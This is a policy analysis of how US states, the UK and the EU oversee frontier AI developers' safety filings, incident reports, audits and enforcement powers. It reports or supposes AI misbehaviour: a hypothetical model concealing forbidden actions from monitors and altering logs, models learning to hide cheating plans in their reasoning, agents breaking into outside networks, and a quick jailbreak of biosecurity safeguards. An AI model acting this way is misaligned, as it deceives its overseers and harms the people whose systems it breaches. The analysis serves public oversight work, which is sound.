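DIGIT, the new office within DFS, is trying to build this expertise. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, is deputy director for the RAISE Act, and existing DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity, technology regulation and AI are also working on the law, according to WRFA. The levy on large developers should help fund further hiring. But DIGIT's job is much wider than reading frontier AI filings. The National Law Review reported that Governor Hochul, when she announced the office, made it responsible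 for New York's AI and digital technology laws in general. Her agenda included labels for AI-generated content and a register of data brokers. Companies and consumers will probably ask about those subjects far more often than about sabotage by an unreleased model.

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. It will also independently evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems, The Paypers reported. The centre began with $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda and $25 million from the state, according to the state university system (SUNY, 2026).

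The centre could give New York a research capacity that Cal OES lacks. University researchers can run experiments that a regulator has no time for, and their salaries don't depend on a developer renewing a contract. But the centre would need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, because the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to hand them over. The centre is also too new for anyone to know how useful its reviews will be.

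### Why not start with AI experts?

Cal OES, which receives AI safety reports, also manages wildfires, but it already has much that a new agency of machine-learning researchers would lack. It runs a 24-hour warning centre and knows which agencies to call in an emergency. At a budget hearing in March 2026, its acting director, Tina Curry, told legislators that Cal-CSIC and the state's threat-assessment centre were in "real time connection" with federal partners and the intelligence community (transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5* (2026)). If an AI agent were attacking a water company at 3 a.m., these contacts would matter more than detailed knowledge of how the developer had trained it.

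Cal-CSIC already handles evidence from cyberattacks, so it should also be able to keep disclosures secure. This matters because developers will be reluctant to describe their models' weaknesses to an office that might leak them. Financial and consumer-protection regulators have enforcement experience. They know how to spot an evasive answer and build a case that holds up in court, which AI researchers generally don't. Adding a few researchers to an office like this also seems easier than teaching a group of researchers how to run one.

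That last argument works only if the office adds the researchers, and this is the weakest point in the case for the existing bodies. Cal OES has one publicly named specialist in frontier AI risk. If he is ill, leaves, or misjudges a filing, it isn't clear who would fill in for him or correct him. The secrecy rules make this worse by preventing him from sending a puzzling summary to former colleagues for their opinion. An office with so few experts may also give too much weight to the developer's explanations, because the developer's staff know the model better and can provide more detail than the office can check.

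A lack of technical expertise matters more for some filings than for others. Any competent emergency office will pay attention to a report that someone has died. But in the internal-use summaries, developers will usually conclude that the risk is low, and only a specialist is likely to notice when the evidence doesn't support that conclusion.

### What the UK does differently

The UK government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its staff test leading models themselves, often before release, and publish some of the results.

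Testing gives the institute information that even a careful reader of company documents could easily miss. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares the safeguards on two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. Both developers could have written that experts had tested their safeguards, but a regulator would not have learned from this that one set took over 40 times as long to break.

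However, the institute lacks a regulator's powers, so it relies on companies to grant access voluntarily and can't fine them for refusing. California can require filings but has no laboratory to check them. Matching the institute would cost well over a hundred times what the governor proposed for Cal OES's work on SB 53, which is hard to justify for reading one filing a week. A team of perhaps five to ten people who could question developers and commission tests from others would probably provide much of the benefit at a small fraction of the cost.

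### Borrowing expertise

Placements like Chen's are the quickest way to build such a team. They let an agency avoid rigid job classifications, and CCST, which employs the advisers, says this arrangement ensures an independent scientific perspective. But the agency can lose an adviser's knowledge when the adviser leaves. Cal OES could reduce this risk by pairing each adviser with permanent staff and recording its reasons for every assessment, so that a successor can see why an unusual filing seemed acceptable.

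Independence is harder to protect, because the field is small and people change jobs within it quickly. Contributors to the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote included Chen; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic; and Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, who has joined OpenAI. Chen may also have to assess companies he once advised on their frameworks. There is nothing improper in this, and his familiarity with those companies is one of the reasons he is useful, but it would be sensible for someone else to review any framework he helped write. A long ban on moving to developers would give the public more confidence, though it would also discourage some of the few qualified applicants.

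California is also considering outside evaluators. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. In September 2026 he asked experts to consider placing evaluators inside developers' laboratories and having them verify the risk assessments developers file, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Random Lengths News also reported that the November proposals went further, calling for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Evaluators with that access could tell the state whether a summary matched what was happening inside the company.

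Auditors would also have an incentive to please developers if developers chose and paid them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The November proposals would let the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical expertise. They would also have the state consider assigning auditors to developers itself. Assigning auditors looks more valuable than licensing them, because an auditor that depends on the state for its next job has less reason to please the developer.

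A government that relied on outside evaluators would still need its own expertise. If it can't tell a good sabotage assessment from a bad one, it will also struggle to decide which auditors to license. It could make that decision easier by giving applicants a model with a planted fault, as Marks and colleagues did, and checking who finds it. Somebody would still have to design the exercise and make sure the planted fault resembled the faults that matter in practice.

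The states could also share specialists. From January 2027, California, New York and Illinois will all receive summaries of the same developers' risks, and it makes little sense for three small offices to interpret them separately. A joint team could hire experts in cyberattacks, biology and model testing, whereas each state alone might be able to hire only one generalist. The team could also consult the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, or outside experts, as the EU's AI Office can through its scientific panel. A mistake by the team could mislead all three states, so they would need a safeguard, perhaps a second expert to review the most important filings.

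Confidentiality is the main obstacle to consultation between the states. New York's law expressly allows DIGIT to share summaries of internal use, but SB 53 doesn't expressly allow Cal OES to do the same. DIGIT's staff could therefore ask Chen about a claim that looked wrong, but he might not be able to ask them about a claim in a summary submitted to California.

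## What can a US state do to follow up a report?

When an official finds a gap in a filing, the mildest option is to ask the developer about it. With stronger powers, a state could inspect the developer's records, test its model, order it to hand over documents or change its practices, halt the model, or penalise the company. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois contain few of these powers. For the rest, the states depend mostly on older laws that let their attorneys general investigate businesses.

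| Power | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask questions** | Yes, but SB 53 creates no duty to answer | A named contact receives questions (§ 1428(3)(d)); no express duty to answer | Same as New York (Section 18(c)(4)) |
| **Compel documents** | Attorney General, by subpoena (Government Code § 11181) | DIGIT, by writing a reporting rule (§ 1429); Attorney General, by subpoena (Executive Law § 63(12)) | Attorney General, by subpoena under consumer fraud law (815 ILCS 505/4) |
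| **Inspect or test** | No express power to test a model | No express power to test a model | Private auditors examine records from 2028 (Section 10(d)); no state testing |
| **Order changes** | Only through a court (Business and Professions Code § 17203) | Only through a court (Executive Law § 63(12)) | Only through a court (815 ILCS 505/7) |
| **Halt a model** | No express power | Unregistered developers may not operate (§ 1428(1)); no express power to halt a model for safety reasons | Same as New York (Section 18(a)) |
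| **Penalise** | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation (§ 22757.15) | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million (§ 1427); DIGIT, $1,000 a day over registration (§ 1428(5)) | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million (Section 25); emergency agency, $1,000 a day over registration (Section 18(e)) |

### California's gap

SB 53 lets a developer amend its report (§ 22757.13(c)(3)) but gives Cal OES no express power to demand an amendment. Cal OES also cannot use SB 53 to question a developer's staff, enter its offices, test its model or order it to do anything. It can still ask, and a developer that wants good relations with the state will probably answer, but refusing would not breach SB 53.

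Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, by suing a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. He can sue if the developer failed to publish or send a required document, made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failed to report an incident, or broke its own frontier AI framework. A very short report that covers the four required items does not give him grounds to sue. Even a report that turns out to be wrong may be lawful, because the ban on false or misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

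The framework is probably the most useful of the four grounds, because the developer must follow its own published plan for responding to incidents. If a company promised to suspend any model that evaded monitoring and then kept such a model running, the Attorney General could sue. But the company writes its own framework, and if it commits only to "appropriate action," the state has very little to enforce. Any company can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

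The penalty is also small for companies of this size, because $1 million is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations.

### The Attorney General's older powers

Under sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code, the head of a state department can investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction, send written questions, and subpoena witnesses and documents. The Attorney General has these powers as head of the Department of Justice, and SB 53 leaves them intact. He can use them without first filing a lawsuit. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court compared this power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or just to make sure that nobody has broken the law.

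The Attorney General could therefore subpoena the logs that a model altered, the engineers' messages about it, or the full assessment behind a one-page summary. But he would first need to hear about the incident, and Cal OES has no duty to tell him. His demand would have to be specific and relevant to something he has the authority to investigate, and a company could contest it in court for weeks or months. The company could also have its lawyers run the internal investigation, which would shield some of their analysis but not the underlying logs. It is much less clear whether a subpoena could require a developer to let officials test an unreleased model.

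The same sections might conceivably help Cal OES itself, but they apply to the heads of departments, and Cal OES is an office under the Governor. SB 53 doesn't settle whether they cover it.

The California Attorney General would need a court order to force a company to change its conduct. He can seek one against any unlawful business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and courts often let him base the claim on a breach of another statute. He could argue that a developer that ignored its own framework had engaged in such a practice, and ask the judge to make it comply. The argument seems plausible, but it would be new for SB 53.

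States have already used general laws against AI companies. The Criterion AI, a blog relaying a Reuters interview from February 2026, reported that California Attorney General Rob Bonta was investigating xAI over non-consensual sexual images made by its chatbot, Grok. He had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in January. Such a letter is a warning rather than an order, but a state can send one without a frontier AI law. State attorneys general have generally turned to broad consumer protection laws when AI agents have intruded on other organisations' websites, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). California has also sued OpenAI.

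### New York can write new rules

Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets DIGIT adopt regulations and consider further reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". Cal OES does not have this power. DIGIT could, for example, require a second report 30 days after the first, covering the cause of the incident, the model involved and what the company had changed. It could borrow much of the wording from its parent department, DFS, which already makes banks answer its questions about cybersecurity incidents.

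Ignoring such a rule would probably count as failing to send a required document, which the Attorney General can penalise. DIGIT would have a weaker legal basis for a rule allowing its staff to inspect laboratories or suspend models, because the examples in section 1429 all concern information.

Writing a rule also takes time. New York agencies must normally give the public at least 60 days to comment. They can adopt an emergency rule at once if public health, safety or welfare requires it, but the rule lapses after 90 days unless they renew or replace it. Until DIGIT writes a rule, a New York developer can choose whether to amend its report, as in California.

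New York's registration requirement is much weaker than a licence. The New York State Senate gave DIGIT no express power to reject a disclosure statement because a model is dangerous, or to suspend a registration after an incident. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, so a developer that stayed unregistered for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. The Attorney General might also seek the larger penalties for a missing document. When the registration portal opened, a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work, The Paypers reported.

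Registration could still help DIGIT get answers. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could try adding questions about incident response to the form. A developer might object that the form exists to identify companies, not to investigate them. If the developer did answer, false information would cost it $1,000 a day until corrected.

New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, on the same four grounds as in California. The state's Executive Law also lets her investigate repeated or persistent illegality in a business, including by subpoena, and ask a court to stop it. A pattern of missed deadlines could be enough for her to use that law, though a single one might not be.

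The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which New York Attorney General Letitia James announced in November 2026, will do this work. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, develop policy proposals and provide technical expertise to investigators across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It sits in the office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. Legal 500 reported that the unit was still looking for attorneys in late November, about five weeks before the law takes effect.

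ASSET may learn of incidents from workers, without DIGIT's help. In September, James's office issued an alert urging workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity at AI companies. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report activity they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial danger to the public. ASSET could use an engineer's account of an incident to decide which documents to demand and to check whether the company's report left anything out.

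### What Illinois's auditors could check

The other two states have no equivalent to Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028. The Illinois House passed the bill requiring them by 110 votes to none in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, eight months after California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

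The audit covers Section 10 of the Illinois law, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use risk summaries. Incident reports fall under Section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check them directly. But they must check whether the developer follows its framework, including the part on identifying and responding to incidents.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that senior staff will review every case of a model deceiving its monitors. An auditor could ask for the company's internal records of such cases and trace what happened to each. If senior staff had reviewed only one of five recorded cases, the auditor would have found a breach of the framework, and perhaps incidents the company should have reported. The auditor could also compare the internal-use risk summaries with the full assessments to see whether the company had left out an unfavorable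 result.

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. The auditors' report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and explain how they did the audit. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but the developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit.

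The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. If they ask for access to the report, they again get a redacted version. Illinois's public-records exemption mentions unredacted audits "in the possession of" the state, so legislators may have expected the state to obtain some of them another way, such as by subpoena.

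A clean audit would show only that the company had substantially followed the law and its own framework, which it could do even if the framework were weak. The audits will probably be better for detecting broken promises than for assessing whether the promises were good enough.

### One report, three states

Suppose a large developer discovers on Friday 29 January 2027 that an unreleased model has been deceiving the system that monitors it. On Monday 1 February, the developer sends all three states the same three-sentence report: "On 29 January, a model in internal use concealed forbidden actions from its monitors. This happened outside any test and materially increased catastrophic risk. An investigation is under way."

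Suppose also that some of the engineers using the model work in New York. The RAISE Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state (§ 1425), so DIGIT might never hear about an unreleased model developed and used only in San Francisco.

On the first day, officials in California, New York and Illinois can call the developer and ask whether the model is still running. Cal OES can forward the report to California's attorney general. New York's DIGIT must consider sending it to that state's attorney general, and the Illinois attorney general already has a copy. But none of the receiving offices can order the developer to switch the model off, or even to preserve its logs. SB 53's record-keeping rule covers published documents, not evidence from incidents. The best first step might therefore be a letter from an attorney general announcing an investigation,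 because a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence.

In a disaster, California's Governor can proclaim a state of emergency, for causes that include cyberterrorism, and then commandeer private property. That could in principle include a data centre, but a log-tampering incident that hurt nobody would almost certainly not qualify as an emergency.

By day 30, in early March, California's Attorney General could have issued a subpoena and, if the company resisted, asked a judge to enforce it. If he hadn't seen the report, Cal OES could only have asked its questions again. DIGIT could have adopted an emergency rule requiring a fuller account if it could justify the urgency. Otherwise, any rule it had proposed would still be open for comment.

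Illinois's Attorney General could also investigate, but would find it harder to show that the company had broken a law. The state's framework requirement doesn't begin until 2028, so the company's failing to follow its framework would not yet be a violation there. His consumer fraud powers would fit best if the company had advertised monitoring that it knew didn't work.

By day 365, at the end of January 2028, California's Attorney General could have sued a company for violating its framework or making a misleading statement, though the case might well be unfinished. DIGIT could have a permanent rule on follow-up reports and should have four quarterly summaries. If a company still claimed its monitoring was reliable after finding that a model had fooled it, ASSET might be able to pursue that claim as a misleading statement.

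In Illinois, the requirement to hire an auditor would be only a month old, so the state would probably have no audit to read. If the same incident happened in February 2028, an auditor might examine it within the year.

Under all three states' laws, the developer would owe no penalty if it reported on time, told the truth and followed its framework, however dangerous the model was.

### Would stronger powers help?

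The main argument for stronger powers is that they would let a state act faster. A model that has deceived its monitors could still be writing the company's software while lawyers argue over a subpoena, and each day of use might add flaws that someone must later find. Stronger powers would also help the state get better evidence, because engineers remember more in the first week than after a year, and some logs may soon be deleted unless someone decides to keep them.

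One objection is that the threat of a shutdown would discourage reporting even more than hostile questioning would. If California had a 20% chance of discovering a concealed incident, a $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of $200,000. If reporting the incident led to a two-week shutdown that cost the company $10 million, reporting would cost 50 times as much as concealment. This calculation leaves out reputation, conscience and the risk that employees might talk, all of which make concealment less attractive. But it suggests that a state that adds a power to halt models should also raise the penalty for hiding incidents.

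Officials could also misjudge the technical effects of an order. If they ordered one model switched off, the company might go back to an older one with weaker safeguards. Ordering the developer in the hypothetical case to train away the deception could be worse, because the model might get better at deceiving. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for revealing in its written reasoning that it planned to cheat, it could learn to hide the plan and keep cheating. With so few specialists, the receiving offices would struggle to foresee such effects.

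*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The pace of change is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements, but a weak reason to deny Cal OES the power to insist on an answer, because basic questions such as whether a model is still running will make sense however the technology develops.

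The case for requiring developers to answer questions and preserve evidence is therefore much stronger than the case for letting the state halt models. Neither duty would burden an honest developer much, and a foolish question from an official would do far less damage than a foolish order. If California adopts the shutdown power in Newsom's November proposals, a short suspension with prompt review by a judge and an independent expert would be safer than an open-ended order, because the state could correct a mistake within days.

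## How does the EU AI Office supervise through the documents it receives?

The European Union has most of the follow-up powers that the three American states lack. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can require a developer to answer questions and test the developer's model. The Commission can then fine the company or take the model off the European market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By late November the Commission had announced only requests for information, so nobody yet knows how the stronger powers work in practice.

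### Which models count, and what their providers file

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the capabilities of the most advanced models. These include models above the 10^25-operation threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller ones based on factors such as their number of users. According to the Commission's guidance, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can also change the threshold.

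A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, which the provider may learn before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

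Providers file documents through a secure platform called EU SEND. According to the European Commission, the platform accepts notifications, requests for reassessment and reports of serious incidents. Technical documentation about a model stays with the provider until the AI Office asks for it.

Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice file two more documents. Independent experts drafted the Code, which the EU published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A signatory's *Safety and Security Framework* describes how it manages systemic risk in general. Its *Model Report* applies the framework to one model and gives evaluation results and the company's reasons for considering the remaining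 risk acceptable. The AI Office should normally have the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale.

European officials receive more detail than California's, who see only the published version of each framework. In the EU, the public sees at most a summary. Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its release, in case the AI Office asks for them. These terms come from the Code's Safety and Security chapter, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

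### What signatories report after an incident

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. The Code does. A signatory must send its first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying out its own;
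- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

Companies have more time to report a death than a network break-in, probably because an intruder may still be inside the network, while it can take longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death. In every case, the deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

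The first report covers seven items: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, the company's response, and anything the company thinks the authorities should do. Later reports add a root cause analysis and any related patterns the company found in its monitoring, including near misses. California requires four items and no follow-up report.

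Suppose a signatory learns on 3 March 2027 that its model has broken into a water company's network. It must send the AI Office a first report by 8 March, or by 5 March if the attack has seriously and irreversibly disrupted the water supply. The report can leave out the root cause if the signatory doesn't know it yet, but the signatory must send an update by 5 April and at least every four weeks after that. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm and deal with the risk, so the signatory largely decides when the updates stop.

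This schedule would give officials much of what they would otherwise have to ask for, but some important events could still go unreported. The Code adopts the Act's definition of a serious incident, which centres on actual harm, and that definition overrides the Code's own wording. A company could argue that a theft of weights that had hurt nobody did not qualify, even though the Code sets a deadline for reporting such thefts. The Commission could reply that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property.

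The earlier example of a model that altered its own monitoring logs would probably not trigger an incident report in Europe either. Signatories report a near miss when it seems connected to a serious incident, and the altered logs had harmed nobody. The AI Office might learn about the alteration from an updated Model Report or by asking.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission doesn't have to act on any filing. The Act says that the Commission "may" act at every step in the table below, and sets no deadline for reading an incident report.

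| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it can do | The provider's protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert from the scientific panel** (Article 90) | The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or meets the conditions for systemic risk | Use the powers below to investigate | The panel must give reasons |
| **Information request** (Article 91) | It needs to assess compliance, or the panel makes a well-supported request | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the possible fines |
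| **Evaluation** (Article 92) | The answers are insufficient, or it needs to investigate systemic risk | Test the model or appoint experts to do so | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board of member states; the provider can object to an expert |
| **Measures** (Article 93) | For mitigation, an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern; for restriction or recall, the step is "necessary and appropriate" | Request safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The provider can offer binding commitments instead if the AI Office opens a dialogue |
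| **Fine** (Article 101) | The provider has broken the rules or refused an earlier step, intentionally or negligently | Fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A hearing on preliminary findings, then review by the EU's Court of Justice |

The European Commission can request information without an incident or suspicion of wrongdoing. Under the Commission's text of *Article 91*, it can demand the documents that a provider must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. If the model with the altered logs were on the European market, officials could ask for the logs, the engineers' analysis and the evidence behind any claim in the Model Report that monitoring would catch tampering. The EU can fine a provider for not answering, which SB 53 permits, or for giving a misleading answer.

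The AI Office can also test the model instead of relying on the company's answers. *Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's procedural rules for evaluations and fines, goes much further. It lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

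The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work. This is sensible because a company that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. To investigate the altered logs, evaluators might give the model realistic software tasks under monitoring and check whether it tampered again.

Outside experts can run these tests if they are independent of AI companies. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. This should limit conflicts of interest, though it would also shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators.

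The wording on what happens after an evaluation is less clear. In the European Commission's text, *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly cover documentation and representatives in the EU. It doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties to mitigate systemic risk and report incidents, so the Commission seems to need an evaluation before it can demand better safeguards. But the article sets no such condition for a recall, a far more drastic step. EU law requires penalties and restrictions to be proportionate, so a court would probably still expect strong evidence.

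The Commission can act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, based on an initial finding that a provider has broken the law. A provider might challenge an emergency ban by arguing that it goes beyond what the Act authorised, which was for the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fining proceedings.

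Fines could hurt even the largest developers. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million for any company with turnover above €500 million, and a company with turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, although evidence can go in annexes. The provider can read the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file unredacted if they agree to keep it confidential. *Article 101* lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

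### The first four months

The AI Office heard early about the most prominent incidents of 2026. Commission officials said on 31 July, two days before the new powers began, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them privately about their agents' break-ins before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The first formal requests followed within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which dates them to 29 August, distinguishes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models, and went to an undisclosed number of developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests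 from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, but the safety inquiry may have involved fewer companies than that figure suggests.

In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. It also linked the requests directly to the summer's break-ins.

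Virkkunen described the sequence differently in Lisbon on 9 November. She said the August requests had concerned the companies' general precautions. All the companies had replied and the AI Office was still analysing their answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission did not send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents until 6 November. It asked how many had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

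The specific questions came 14 weeks after the officials said they knew of the break-ins. The AI Office was in contact with both companies in the meantime and may have learned a good deal from informal answers. But the questions were basic, and the Code's incident reports should already have covered most of them.

Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked complete information, and had sometimes learned of cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She did not say how many reports it had received, and the Commission was asking the companies how many incidents there had been. She attributed the incomplete information to companies sometimes not knowing what their own agents are doing.

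If she is right, tighter deadlines won't help much. A signatory has five days to report a breach after it becomes aware of its model's involvement, so the five days never begin if it notices nothing. The Code tries to deal with this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police reports, news coverage, social media and research papers, and to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report them. The Commission's August questions about monitoring therefore matter for incident reporting too.

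Another possible explanation is that companies don't think they have to report everything. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and several of the agents were in tests when they broke into outside systems. A Commission official answered that the Act does apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

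The text gives the official's reading some support, because the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks a real company is arguably operating in those conditions, even though its developer never intended a real-world test. No court has ruled on this. If the companies won, some of their past reports would turn out to have been voluntary, and they could send fewer in future.

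### Who evaluates the filings

The Commission has been vague about how many people at the AI Office can assess a frontier model. In 2025 the whole Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and it also has to support AI research and industry. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission's explanation of what would change in August, says that the Office has established the "structures and competencies" for enforcement but gives no staff number. The UK's AI Security Institute probably has considerably more people who can test models.

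To add capacity, the AI Office has put out a tender for outside technical help with AI safety, part of which concerns evaluating AI agents. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it needn't rely only on providers' word, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German news site Heise. These were still under construction in September. A legal right to a model's weights is of limited use to an office that has nowhere safe to run them, and a leak from the regulator would itself be a disaster.

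The scientific panel gives the Office a second source of expertise. Its 60 independent experts include Yoshua Bengio, and its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The panel can prompt an information request, and the Commission can appoint its members directly as evaluators. It can also send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU. An alert could help if officials had missed a pattern or were reluctant to confront a company. However, it doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and the panel had announced none by late November.

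Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October to discuss the agents' attacks. Punto Informatico reported that the AI Office sent its information requests on the panel's advice. The first requests went out more than six weeks before the meeting, so any advice on them must have come earlier. Outside experts can help frame good questions, but most have other jobs, and reading companies' replies every week requires permanent staff.

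### Companies that haven't signed the Code

A provider can refuse to sign the Code and show that it complies with the Act in some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta declined to sign when the Code came out. A non-signatory with a systemic-risk model must still notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. But the provider has not promised to report a breach within five days or to send a Model Report before release. If it took two weeks to report a breach, the Commission would have to prove that this was an undue delay.

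External testing is another likely source of disagreement. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that providers of very capable models must use external experts to test them. The Code has detailed terms on this, but the Act itself requires only evaluation and adversarial testing, and one of its recitals allows for either internal or external testers. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could reasonably argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

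The Commission has warned companies that have not signed the Code to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them. If Mondaq's account of the August requests is right, it has already begun sending such requests about copyright to companies that avoid informal contact. Signing also helps a company that is later fined, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

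Supervision is harder when a provider is based outside the EU. Chinese companies were among those that received the August requests, according to Arab48. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there to answer on its behalf, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. The Commission's only real leverage might then be to restrict access to the European market, which would do little about an open-weight model that anyone could already download.

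### The argument over cooperation

Before August, the AI Office could do little more than ask developers for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, from May 2026, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about its Mythos model, but the officials still couldn't say whether they would get access, although the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested it.

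The Commission nevertheless intends to use its formal powers only where discussion with providers isn't enough. In its August explanation, it called technical discussions its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue and perhaps intensify them. It reasoned that discussion clarifies what the rules require and helps companies improve how they assess and reduce risks, and that most of the relevant providers have already signed the Code.

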